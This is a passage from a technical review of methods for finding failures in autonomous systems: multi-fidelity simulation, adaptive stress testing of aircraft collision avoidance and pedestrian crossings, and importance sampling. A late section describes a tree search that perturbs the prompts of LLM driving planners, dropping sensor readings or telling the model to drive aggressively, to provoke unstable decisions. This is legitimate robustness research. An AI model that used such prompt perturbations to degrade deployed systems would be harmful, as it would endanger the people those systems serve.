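The breakdown also bears on the main argument for SimFusion, that agreement is much easier to learn than the behaviour of a whole driving system. The simulators disagreed on 93% of the Autoware scenarios that failed in at least one of them, and on 96% of the FrenetiX ones, so predicting disagreement was almost the same task as predicting that at least one simulator would report a failure. Predicting disagreement may still be easier than predicting an exact safety score.

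The classifiers' test results don't settle this. Sorokin and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.87 for braking, 0.86 for the cut-in and 0.75 for the lane change. If "agree" is the class they scored, a rule that always predicted agreement would get about 0.88 on the pooled Autoware data and 0.77 on FrenetiX. Precision is a little more encouraging for the lane change, where the classifier was right 74% of the time when it predicted agreement, compared with 62% for the constant rule.

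### What the searches found

Sorokin and colleagues ran six searches with each method on each test. Their surrogate-assisted baseline predicts the safety score and skips the accurate run when the prediction is clearly a pass or clearly a failure. These are the average numbers of confirmed failures per search:

| Test | Cheap only | Accurate only | Surrogate-assisted | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
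| Pedestrian braking | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |
| Average | 8 | 74 | 96 | 156 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as accurate-only testing and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate-assisted search. Braking raises the 2.1 average considerably, because the ratio was 3.2 there, compared with 2.7 in the lane change and 1.4 in the cut-in.

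Extra speed explains the result best in the lane change, where SimFusion completed 118 tests per search and accurate-only testing completed 70. SimFusion completed only 14% more tests in braking and slightly fewer in the cut-in. In those two maneuvers, the difference was that a larger share of its scenarios failed, 60% instead of 20% in braking and 58% instead of 40% in the cut-in. It is unclear why routing would have this effect, but the cheap simulator's scores may change more smoothly from one scenario to the next and so guide the search better.

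To measure the classifier's contribution, Sorokin and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of simulator. SimFusion found 17% more failures than random routing on Autoware and 22% more on FrenetiX. If the 22% refers to the same lane-change searches, random routing found about 36 failures per search, compared with 16 from accurate-only testing. In that case, about 70% of the improvement came from mixing the simulators and the rest from the classifier, which conflicts with the paper's conclusion that the gains come from the learned model and not from having two simulators.

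SimFusion also found a wider variety of failures. Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failures from all methods by features such as speed and smallest gap, then counted how many groups each method found. In braking, SimFusion found failures in 94% of the groups, accurate-only testing in 60% and the surrogate-assisted search in 11%. The surrogate-assisted search found more than twice as many failures as accurate-only testing, but nearly all were of a few kinds.

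### The cost of the pairs and the failures still missed

Across all the searches, SimFusion ran the accurate simulator 3,085 times, 31% fewer than the 4,500 runs in accurate-only testing. Total computing time did not fall, because the searches lasted equally long and SimFusion used part of that time to run the cheap simulator.

The count also leaves out the 592 accurate runs in the training pairs, and adding them reduces the saving to 18%. At least some of the confirmation runs are missing too. Every confirmed failure needs an accurate run, but in braking the six searches produced 1,481 confirmed failures and the count includes only 1,447 accurate runs.

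Sorokin and colleagues include the training time in one comparison. Collecting the Autoware pairs took 7.4 hours. Spread over six searches, this raises the time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still below the 99 seconds of the surrogate-assisted search. A team that ran only one braking search would take about 152 seconds per failure, slightly longer than the 142 seconds of testing only in the accurate simulator. A second search would lower the average to about 98 seconds if the classifier were still valid, which is doubtful if the testers changed the driving software between searches.

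The audit of cheap passes mentioned earlier found missed-failure rates of 20% for braking and 16% for the lane change, but its sample size is not stated. With 25 reruns, for example, 20% would mean five failures, and the true rate could be from 7% to 41%. If the reported rates are right, the six braking searches missed up to about 195 failures while finding 1,481, and the lane-change searches missed up to about 60 while finding 263. A separate audit of the classifier used ten scenarios per configuration. In braking, the share of true agreements the classifier recognised fell from 97% in training to 72% during the search. One likely reason is that the search moves into regions where the training set has few examples.

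### Correcting the predicted score of one scenario

Parashar and colleagues estimate a score for how dangerous a scenario is, which a verdict of "agree" or "disagree" does not provide, and use cheap runs to improve the estimate. In earlier work on failure search, *Cost-Aware Discovery of Contextual Failures Using Bayesian Active Learning* (2025), Parashar, Zhang and colleagues got their extra information from human experts instead.

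The correction comes from a statistical technique called a control variate. To estimate the average of one quantity from a few samples, statisticians find a second quantity that is correlated with the first and easier to measure. If the samples are unusual in the second quantity, they are probably unusual in the first too, so statisticians adjust the estimate to compensate.

For a candidate x, the testers choose scenarios close to it. For n of these they have a cheap score g and a predicted accurate score f̂. For another k they have only the cheap score. The estimate is

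$$\hat\mu(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f_i+\beta\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}g_j-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i\right),\qquad \beta=\frac{k}{n+k}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat f,g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)}$$

Suppose there are four pairs, and a gap under 1 m is a failure.

| Nearby scenario | Cheap gap g | Predicted accurate gap f̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m | 0.4 m |
| 2 | 2.0 m | 0.8 m |
| 3 | 3.0 m | 2.2 m |
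| 4 | 4.0 m | 2.6 m |
| Average | 2.5 m | 1.5 m |

The covariance divided by the variance is 0.8, with both calculated from the four pairs for simplicity. With 12 more cheap runs, k/(n + k) is 0.75, so β is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If those 12 runs have an average gap of 1.5 m, the four paired scenarios were 1 m safer in the cheap simulator than the neighbourhood as a whole. The estimate becomes 1.5 + 0.6 × (1.5 − 2.5) = 0.9 m, which changes the candidate from a predicted pass to a predicted failure.

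In this calculation, f̂ comes from a surrogate model, usually a neural network, trained on the accurate runs. No accurate result enters the calculation directly. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that the correction reduces random variation in the local average but leaves the surrogate's bias in place. If the surrogate and the cheap simulator both miss a perception failure, the formula will miss it too.

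The size of the benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the predicted accurate scores and the cheap ones:

$$\text{variance of the estimate}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{n+k}\,\rho^{2}\right)$$

In the failure regions of their main driving task, the correlation ρ was about 0.15, so even unlimited cheap runs would reduce the variance by only 2%. In their perception task, ρ was 0.5, so the limit was 25%.

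The estimate is also an average over the neighbourhood, so a single dangerous scenario among safe ones can have little effect on it. Parashar and colleagues propose shrinking the neighbourhood where the surrogate's predictions change quickly. But their formula changes the radius only modestly, always keeping it between 27% and 50% of the way from the smallest permitted value to the largest.

### Exploring next to known territory

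If testers chose scenarios by predicted score alone, they would keep returning to the same failures. Parashar and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards exploration. They sort the scenarios already tested into clusters. For each candidate, Z is the cluster it belongs to, or "new" if it fits none of them, and R records whether a run there would open up new territory. The exploration term is the mutual information between the two, meaning how much knowing R would reduce the uncertainty about Z:

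$$I(Z;R)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid R)$$

Each cluster receives a weight of exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the candidate's distance from the cluster's centre and ℓ is the cluster's typical spread. "New" always receives a weight of 1. Dividing by the total turns these weights into probabilities. With one cluster and plausible values for the chance of opening new territory, the term behaves as follows:

| Distance from the centre | Probability of "new" | Chance that a new cluster opens territory | Exploration term |
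|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 0.01 bits |
| 2 spreads | 88% | 98% | 0.45 bits |
| 4 spreads | 99.97% | nearly 100% | 0.004 bits |

A candidate at the centre of a cluster would almost certainly not start a new one, and a candidate four spreads away certainly would, so running either would remove little or no uncertainty about its cluster. By Parashar and colleagues' formulas, the term therefore favours scenarios just outside the tested area, although they describe it as favouring scenarios far from everything tested. Favouring the nearer scenarios may be an advantage, because the most distant ones are often bizarre.

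"Well-supported" here means close to scenarios the testers have already run. The term contains no p(x), so any preference for likely scenarios has to come from the list of candidates, as it does when that list consists of real driving logs.

### Four tasks

Parashar and colleagues tried the method on driving, walking, grasping and perception. The number of accurate runs includes the random runs used to train the first surrogate.

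| Task | Cheap test | Test that counts | Accurate runs | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, motion planning | Replay in which the planner doesn't control the car | Simulation in which it does | 20 + 150 | 4 |
| Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot | Physics simulation | The real robot | 10 + 20 | 2 |
| SIMPLER, a robot arm lifting a can | Photorealistic simulator | A similar one with added visual noise | 10 + 60 | 3 |
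| KITTI, detecting vehicles | Synthetic copies of street scenes | The real scenes | not stated | not stated |

On nuPlan, a scenario counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.3. About 32% of the scenarios chosen by Parashar and colleagues' method failed, compared with 27% for Sinha and colleagues' method, 24% for a method that picks the worst predicted scenarios while spreading its choices over clusters, and 21 to 23% for random sampling. Their method found roughly 50 failures, and random sampling found 35 to 40. When Parashar and colleagues removed the cheap results from the formula, the failure rate rose slightly, to 35%, and the failures became a little less varied. The improvement over the other methods therefore came from the surrogate and the exploration term, as the variance formula predicts for a correlation of 0.15.

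**Walking robot.** Each scenario was a set of commanded forward, sideways and turning velocities. A run failed if the robot's average tracking error exceeded 0.7. The method had a failure rate of 60%, against 50% for the method of Sinha and colleagues, but with only two repeats that difference could easily be chance. For errors of at least 1.0, the rates were 20% and zero. The comparison also included random sampling but gave no failure count for it. Many of the failures had little to do with walking. The robot moved inside a square of cardboard boxes, and at high speeds it came close enough to a box to trigger its obstacle avoidance, which stopped it. The simulated robot also used a different controller from the real one, so the two systems differed in more than fidelity.

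Each robot arm scenario consisted of 19 numbers covering the can's position, the camera, the lighting and distracting objects. Parashar and colleagues plotted the results but didn't give failure counts. The baselines included random sampling, a clustering method with a Gaussian process, and their own method without exploration, which did about as well as random sampling. Each run was scored only as a success or failure, so without exploration the search depended heavily on the few failures in its first ten runs. Most of the failures it found involved visual clutter.

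For vehicle detection, Parashar and colleagues compared versions of their own method. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a failure, and coverage measures how far apart the failures are.

| Version | Share that failed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 0.78 |
| No cheap results, same number of samples | 14% | 0.79 |
| Exploration term only | 11% | 0.91 |
| No exploration term | 30% | 0.60 |

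The second row is the clearest evidence that results from the cheap simulator can help. A surrogate's predictions take almost no time, so testers could reduce random variation by generating more of them. The version in that row did so and still found far fewer failures than the full method. The last row shows that the exploration term adds variety but reduces the number of failures found.

According to the abstract, the method finds up to twice as many failures as the baselines. In the two tasks with published counts for competing methods, it found about 20% more than the strongest one at the main threshold. In nuPlan, random sampling produced a failure in one of every four or five runs, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a system that fails once in 10,000.

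### Correcting a model built for another system

Testers often have records from an earlier version of the software or from a competitor's software. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, use such records to train a neural network that predicts the probability of failure, then correct the network as they test the new system. Their method, IRTest, corrects for differences between two systems under test and has no cheap simulator.

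With a small probability ε, IRTest draws a scenario from the operating distribution and tests it regardless of the network's prediction. Otherwise, it keeps drawing from the same distribution until the network flags a scenario, meaning that its predicted chance of failure exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5. Flagged scenarios that are more likely in operation are therefore tested more often. The random draws can eventually reach any failure, but with ε = 0.05, IRTest tests a failure that the network does not flag at one twentieth the rate of random testing.

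Yang and colleagues correct the network in one of two ways. When they can run many tests, they retrain it on the new results after every 5,000 tests. When they can run fewer, they combine three networks trained on different systems and adjust only how much each network counts. Flagged scenarios are over-represented in the results, so both methods have to account for this. The second does so by giving each flagged result a smaller weight.

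They tried both versions in three toy environments: predators chasing prey, agents moving to landmarks without colliding, and a two-legged walker. Average precision measures how well a network ranks failures above safe scenarios, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Environment | Retraining: start | After 10,000 tests | After 150,000 tests | Combination: start | After 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
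| Predators | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Walker | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

After 10,000 tests, the combination performed best in every environment. However, Yang and colleagues gave it an advantage by training one of the three networks on the system under test. A team with a new system would not have such a network. In two of the environments, an equal mix of the three networks performed better before any testing than the retrained network did after 10,000 tests.

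Better ranking did not always mean finding more kinds of failure. With ε at 0.05, the share of flagged predator scenarios that truly failed rose from 6% to 32% over 150,000 tests, but the network's recall, the share of true failures it flagged, fell from 56% to 14%. An expensive simulator also allows far fewer than 150,000 tests.

### What each method has to learn

The methods differ in how much they ask of their training data, and in whether likelihood has any influence on the next run.

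| Method | What it learns | What it learns from | Role of p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-simulator Gaussian process | The size of the cheap simulator's error | Runs in both simulators | Depends on the acquisition function |
| SimFusion | Whether the two verdicts match | 592 paired scenarios, before the search | None |
| Parashar and colleagues | The accurate score, and how it varies with nearby cheap scores | 10 to 20 accurate runs at first, more during the search | Only through the list of candidates |
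| Yang and colleagues | The chance that this system fails | Up to a million runs of other systems, then tests of this one | Draws every scenario from it |

SimFusion uses the least detailed prediction, a single yes or no. It searches for critical failures without weighting them by likelihood, so its 2.1-fold gain in the number of failures found may not hold for likely failures.

Testers could use the same paired runs to look for likely failures. They would draw scenarios from p(x), run each one in the cheap simulator, and train the classifier to predict the accurate simulator's verdict from the scenario and the cheap simulator's verdict. The classifier's output would be the failure chance q used in the one-step rule.

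Including the cheap simulator's verdict matters a great deal. SimFusion's classifier runs before either simulator, so it can't use the verdict. In the breakdown of the Autoware data above, a scenario that fails in the cheap simulator has a 9% chance of failing in the accurate one, and a scenario that passes has a 6% chance, even though the average agreement rate is 78.5%. Unless the classifier can separate the scenarios much further, the values of q will be so similar that p(x) almost entirely determines the order of the accurate runs.

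## Adaptive stress testing and its transfer to accurate simulators

The methods described so far choose among scenarios that testers can write down before the run starts. Some failures depend on the order of events during the run, for example when a pedestrian hesitates and then walks on just as the car's sensors misjudge the distance. If three things can happen at each of 50 time steps, there are about 7 × 10²³ possible sequences, too many to list or screen. Adaptive stress testing builds sequences one step at a time and uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure.

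### States, disturbances and rewards

At time step t, the simulator is in a state sₜ, which describes the system under test and its surroundings. A search program, called the adversary, chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a measured distance. The system under test reacts, and the simulator moves to its next state. A model of normal conditions gives the transition likelihood p(xₜ | sₜ), the probability (or density) of that disturbance in that state.

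The scenario is now the whole sequence of disturbances, and its likelihood is the product of the likelihoods of its steps. Lee and colleagues therefore look for

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_T\in E$$

where E is the set of failure states and T is the step at which the run ends. Reinforcement learning works with rewards rather than constraints, so they give the adversary this reward at each step:

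$$R(s_t,x_t)=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The bonus R_E is the same for every failure. The miss distance d measures how far a passing run was from failing. A run that fails earns a total of

$$G=R_E+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log p(x_t\mid s_t)=R_E+\log\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)$$

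A logarithm rises whenever its argument rises, so the failing path with the highest total is also the most likely one. (Lee and colleagues credit the logarithm's convexity, but it is concave, and the argument only needs it to be increasing.)

### A three-step example

Suppose a crossing takes three steps. At each one the pedestrian walks on with probability 0.90, pauses with probability 0.08 or breaks into a run with probability 0.02. Two of the 27 possible paths end in a collision, and the bonus is 10. The table shows those two and two that pass:

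| Path | Probability | Sum of logs | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, walk, run | 0.0162 | −4.12 | Fails | 5.88 |
| Walk, pause, pause | 0.0058 | −5.16 | Fails | 4.84 |
| Walk, pause, walk | 0.0648 | −2.74 | Passes with a gap of 1.2 m | −3.94 |
| Walk, walk, walk | 0.7290 | −0.32 | Passes with a gap of 4.0 m | −4.32 |

"Walk, walk, run" scores 1.03 higher than the other failure, which means it is 2.8 times as likely. Running is the rarest of the three moves, but one run lowers the score less than two pauses do.

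The bonus has to be large enough to outweigh the log-likelihoods. Without the bonus, the near miss at −3.94 would score higher than both failures, and the search would return a scenario with no failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) avoids this by penalizing a run that ends without a failure by 100,000 plus 10,000 times the final distance between the car and the pedestrian.

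Their crosswalk example also replaces the log-likelihood with the Mahalanobis distance, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between a disturbance and its average. This can change which failure scores best. Suppose one path has a single disturbance of 3 standard deviations and another has three disturbances of 1.2 each. The distances add up to 3 and 3.6, so the first path scores better. But for normally distributed disturbances, the log-likelihood falls with the square of the distance, which makes the second path about ten times as likely. Testers who want the most likely failure should use the log-likelihood.

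### Tree search and neural networks

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a tree of the disturbances tried so far. Each simulated run extends the tree as follows:

1. Start at the root and choose a disturbance at each point, until the run leaves the part of the tree already built.
2. Add the new point to the tree.
3. Finish the run with disturbances drawn at random from the normal model.
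4. Add up the rewards and update the average reward Q of every disturbance chosen inside the tree.

In the first stage, the search picks the disturbance with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

where N(s) counts visits to the point and N(s, x) counts how often the search chose x there. The second term favours disturbances with few tries. Continuous disturbances need another rule, because a search that kept drawing new ones would never try any of them twice. The search therefore adds a new disturbance only while the number already tried is below kN(s)^α. With the settings in the aircraft study (k = 0.5 and α = 0.85), a point with 100 visits has about 25 disturbances to choose from.

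Lee and colleagues received the collision-avoidance software as a compiled program, so the search could not read or save its internal state. They therefore let the adversary choose random seeds instead of disturbances. A seed fixes every random draw in a step, so the simulator can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there. The simulator only has to output the likelihood of each step, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance.

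A neural network can also act as the adversary. Koren and colleagues train one with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method. The network takes the current state as input and outputs a distribution over disturbances. After each batch of runs, training raises the probability of disturbances that did better than expected, while limiting how much the network changes in each update. A network can apply what it learned in one state to similar states, whereas tree search with seeds treats every seed as unrelated to the others.

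### Near collisions between aircraft

The main study by Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical rate when another aircraft comes too close. RTCA, an aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X in 2018 as the successor to TCAS. Lee and colleagues defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

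Each search started from one encounter, drawn from a traffic model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built from radar data. The sensors had no noise, and pilots obeyed every instruction, with a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. Each search ran 2,000 simulations of up to 50 steps, or up to 100,000 steps per encounter.

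The searches found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had told a pilot to climb or descend but before the pilot reacted, so following the instruction brought them closer together. In others, a pilot first flew against the instruction or suddenly accelerated towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues considered such sudden manoeuvres even rarer than their model predicted, because the model left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots earlier.

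With three aircraft, the searches found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages, and ACAS X told them all to follow the same climb rate. The development team already knew of this weakness and was working on it. The path likelihoods helped distinguish this design problem from a very unlikely combination of manoeuvres. One path with conflicting messages had a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ for a path of similar length in which one aircraft was squeezed between two others.

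Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. They simulated both systems in parallel with the same seeds, rewarding near collisions under ACAS X and penalising them under TCAS. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. Of those 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near collision under ACAS X, all from just 10 encounters. With the roles reversed, the searches found 39 near collisions under TCAS, from 22 encounters. These results agree with the lower collision risk that other studies measured for ACAS X, but the counts are not failure rates, because the search was designed to cause failures.

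In a comparison on 100 encounters with equal computing time, random sampling found no near collisions. That result applies to finding a failure from a given starting position. Lee and colleagues also quote a separate evaluation, in which a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 1.7 in 10,000 over about 6 million encounters from the same traffic model. At that rate, 200,000 random encounters, the same as the number of simulations used in the 100 two-aircraft searches, would include about 35 near collisions. The set-ups differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the tree search was worth its computing time for finding a likely route to failure from each start, and that random sampling over many starts may be a good way to collect many near collisions.

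A path's likelihood also leaves out how likely its starting position was. Lee and colleagues doubted whether aircraft could normally reach the starting positions in one of the failures. To compare failures from different encounters, testers have to multiply each path's likelihood by the likelihood of its starting position.

### Building a scenario or choosing one from a list

Adaptive stress testing needs no shortlist, so it can find a failure that nobody thought to include on one. It also gets some information from every step, because the simulator returns likelihoods and the miss distance even when the run passes.

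The drawback is that the search needs many runs. In the crosswalk tests of Koren and colleagues, a search that used only the accurate simulator took about 45,000 steps, or roughly 900 full runs of 50 steps, to find a failure in the simpler cases. The allocation rules described earlier were designed for budgets of 50 or 100 runs.

The search also tends to return variants of one failure. Once it has found a failing path, it can increase its reward only by finding a more likely one, and the easiest way to do that is to make small changes to the known path. It can then settle on the most likely version of this failure and miss a different failure that is more likely still. Starting from many encounters, as Lee and colleagues did, spreads the search but multiplies the computation required. *Dynasto* (2026) describes a method for driving tests that needs less computation, which is to train an adversary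 once and then replay its behaviour from different starting conditions. The replays revealed failures that the training had missed.

Testers could combine the two approaches by running adaptive stress testing in the faster simulator and adding the failing paths to a shortlist for the accurate one. But a sequence of 50 precisely timed disturbances can easily stop causing a failure when the simulator changes. If the car brakes slightly earlier in the accurate simulator, the pedestrian's pause may come too late to cause a collision, even when a nearly identical sequence would still cause one.

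### The backward algorithm

Koren and colleagues solve this problem by using the cheap failure as a demonstration and training a new adversary around it. The backward algorithm comes from research on video games, where Salimans and Chen used it to learn a difficult game from a single recorded performance. In the failure search it works as follows:

1. Run adaptive stress testing in the cheap simulator until it finds a failure.
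2. Replay the disturbances in the accurate simulator and record the states along the way, whether or not the replay fails.
3. Start training in the accurate simulator ten steps before the end of the path. The adversary chooses all the remaining disturbances.
4. When a batch of runs includes a failure, move the starting point four steps earlier and train again.
5. Continue until training starts from the beginning of the path.

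Near the end of the path, the car and the pedestrian are already close together, so the adversary has only a few choices to get right. By the time training starts 30 steps from the end, the adversary has already learned to handle most of those steps. The first training runs are also short, which saves simulator time if the accurate simulator can start partway through a path. Otherwise, testers have to replay the opening steps every time.

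Training includes random variation, so the adversary can depart from the demonstration. It can correct a pause that comes too late or find a more likely way to cause the same collision.

Some demonstrations from the less accurate simulator will have no counterpart in the accurate one. Koren and colleagues limit the training at each starting point and move the start back when they reach the limit, even if they haven't found a failure. The end of a demonstration is sometimes too unlike any real failure, and an earlier start gives the adversary more room to adjust. If five moves in a row produce no failure, they reject the demonstration as spurious. Most rejections should take few simulation steps because the first runs are so short, but the paper doesn't report how many demonstrations were rejected or how many steps those used.

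### Five case studies

The system under test was a simple formula for following other vehicles, adapted to brake for a pedestrian in the road. In each study, Koren and colleagues made the two simulators differ in one respect. They trained the adversary's network from scratch and, where possible, also started from the network trained in the cheap simulator. The table gives the number of steps before each method found a failure:

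| What the cheap simulator simplified | Cheap steps | Accurate steps, direct search | Accurate steps, backward from scratch | Accurate steps, backward with the cheap network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 (44%) | 15,230 (34%) |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 (28%) | 2,840 (6%) |
| No filter for tracking the pedestrian | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 (42%) | 2,750 (6%) |
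| Simple noise instead of a LiDAR perception system | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 (5%) | not possible |
| Basic simulator instead of NVIDIA's DriveSim | 265,450 | not run | 4,060 in total, network not specified | – |

The largest saving came from the perception study, which is encouraging because perception is what low-fidelity simulators most often leave out. The demonstration contained no sensor noise, so the adversary had to learn in the accurate simulator how to disturb the laser readings. The network trained in the low-fidelity simulator could not be reused there because the two simulators take different numbers of disturbances.

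The DriveSim search took 10 hours, or about 9 seconds per step. At that pace, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four and a half days. However, this was a proof of concept that still used the simple formula as the system under test and had no direct search for comparison.

The percentages leave out steps in the low-fidelity simulator. In the tracking study, training from scratch saved 26,200 accurate steps but needed 112,000 low-fidelity ones, so it saved time only if a low-fidelity step took less than 23% as long as an accurate one. The limit was 38% when training started from the network trained in the low-fidelity simulator. In the time-step study, the method would have saved time even if the low-fidelity simulator had been almost as slow as the accurate one. Koren and colleagues also report a single result per method, with no repeats, and reinforcement learning results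 can vary a good deal between training runs.

Starting from a network trained in the less accurate simulator was faster than training from scratch in all three studies that tried it. In other trials, it never found a failure, although training from scratch did. Koren and colleagues suspect that the pretrained network's actions already varied too little for it to explore. They recommend trying the pretrained network first and training from scratch if it finds no failure.

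The step counts measure how soon a method finds a failure, not how soon it finds the most likely one. In every comparison, the backward algorithm found more likely failures than direct search did. But in the rounding study, its total reward was −730 when it trained a network from scratch and −816 when it started with the network from the low-fidelity simulator. If those rewards are sums of log-likelihoods, as the paper's formula indicates, the second, faster run found a failure about 10³⁷ times less likely than the first. Testers who stop at the first failure may therefore miss far more likely ones.

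### The bias towards failures found cheaply

Koren and colleagues warn that some failures in the accurate simulator may have no close counterpart in the less accurate simulator. Starting from a failure found in the less accurate simulator then steers the search away from them. They consider this a potentially critical flaw when estimating the failure rate, because the estimate could be far too low, but much less of a concern when the aim is to find one likely and instructive failure.

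That is less reassuring for a team that wants the most likely failure, because the low-fidelity simulator may miss it. The perception study shows that the adversary can add disturbances the low-fidelity simulator lacks, so the method can find some missed failures, provided they lie near the demonstration. But if the low-fidelity simulator shows no danger in an otherwise ordinary crossing, the method has no demonstration to start from and may miss a failure there. Testers could guard against this by reserving some tests in the accurate simulator for a direct search, starting from the most common situations.

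### Moving between simulators in both directions

The backward algorithm passes information only from the fast simulator to the accurate one. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, pass it in both directions. Their adversary keeps a separate count for each simulator of how often it has tried each action in each state, and treats a state-action pair as known after enough tries.

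Beard and Baheri call the resulting problem a "knowledge MDP". A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard description of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning, and consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. They add the adversary's knowledge, which is its estimates of those quantities and how much data supports them. The reward can then depend on what the adversary has yet to learn.

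The search begins in the low-fidelity simulator and moves to the accurate one after ten known combinations in a row. It goes back after five unknown combinations in a row if the low-fidelity simulator's result for the current combination is also unknown. The low-fidelity simulator therefore handles most of the early exploration, even after the search has used the accurate one. For each combination, the adversary plans with the most accurate result it counts as known, so accurate runs also correct the low-fidelity model.

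The algorithm also uses knowledge to move the search on from a failure it has already learned. When every step of a path is known, the algorithm finds the step where the best action beats the second best by the widest margin, and lowers the reward there. It repeats this until the adversary chooses a different path.

Beard and Baheri tested the method on a 4 × 4 grid, where the system under test walked towards a goal and an adversary tried to intercept it. In the accurate simulator, a move out of a puddle succeeded only 20% of the time, while the less accurate one ignored the puddles. Over 25 trials, using both simulators found up to six times as many failures per sample early on as using the accurate one alone, but the advantage disappeared once the search had converged. Greatly reducing the reward for familiar paths raised the number of failures found by up to about 15%, while small reductions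 made little difference when the search used both simulators.

This is a very small problem. Two players on 16 squares have 256 joint positions, and the adversary has five actions in each, which gives it 1,280 combinations to learn. Speeds and distances on a road are continuous, so the same combination would almost never occur twice, and Beard and Baheri acknowledge that their version handles only discrete problems. The reward in the experiment also had no log-likelihood term, so the sixfold gain is in failures of any kind, whether or not they are likely.

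### Recent uses in traffic, shipping and language models

Newer studies keep the step-by-step search but often drop the likelihood from the reward. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (Li, Deng and Sun, 2026) searched for collisions on simulated streets in four accident-prone areas of Hong Kong. The adversary steered one vehicle, and the others followed the driver models built into SUMO, a traffic simulator. The reward replaced the log-likelihood with penalties for harsh acceleration, sharp turns and small safety margins, and a bonus for new kinds of collision.

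Over 2,000 runs, 85% of the searches with the penalties caused a collision, compared with 76% without them. The average number of distinct collision paths per run rose from 381 to 428. With the penalties, the adversary mostly braked hard, while without them it used various dangerous manoeuvres about equally often. Hard braking is more realistic, but a penalty for discomfort is not a probability, so the results can't show which collision would happen most often. They measure how easily one badly driven car can cause a crash among standard simulated drivers, not how safe any particular autonomous system is.

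In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary to steer several vessels towards a ship with a collision-avoidance system. The simulator joined components whose internal states the adversary could not see, so they used a network with a memory of earlier observations. They report that the trained adversary also worked in other traffic situations and against another version of the collision-avoidance system. With this kind of reuse, one training run would serve several software releases.

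Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) applied tree search to language models that drive a simulated car in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*. They froze the traffic at one moment and let the adversary change the prompt step by step. It could remove a sensor reading, add noise, reorder the details, drop the worked examples, or tell the model to drive cautiously or aggressively. The adversary's reward for each step was the increase in an "undesirability" score, which measured either how much the model's answers to the same situation varied or how badly the chosen actions turned out.

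In trials without the search, removing or distorting sensor readings changed the decisions of Llama 3.2 3B more often than those of DeepSeek-R1 14B. Both are small by current standards, so the comparison is weak evidence about newer models. The reward again has no likelihood term, so it treats the loss of any sensor as equally plausible. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that testers could penalise the loss of a sensor that seldom fails.

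Each traffic situation has only 240 possible prompt settings. Covering all of them for 20 situations, with five answers each, takes 24,000 model responses, which Chakraborty and colleagues say can cost more than $100. With so few settings, testers could list all 240 instead of searching step by step. They could then weight each setting by how often the sensors involved fail, and divide the model calls among the settings by successive halving, since the same prompt can produce different answers.

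## Importance sampling, and searches that also estimate the failure rate

Adaptive stress testing finds individual failures but doesn't estimate how often the system fails overall. Importance sampling also favours dangerous scenarios, but it weights each result to correct for how strongly that scenario was favoured. The same runs then provide both failures and an estimate of the failure rate, which a team needs when deciding whether to release the software.

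### The estimator and the ideal sampling distribution

Testers draw n scenarios from a sampling distribution q(x) of their own choosing instead of from p(x). (In this section, q(x) always means this distribution, not the failure chance q used earlier.) They run each scenario in the accurate simulator and calculate

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)\le\gamma\}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

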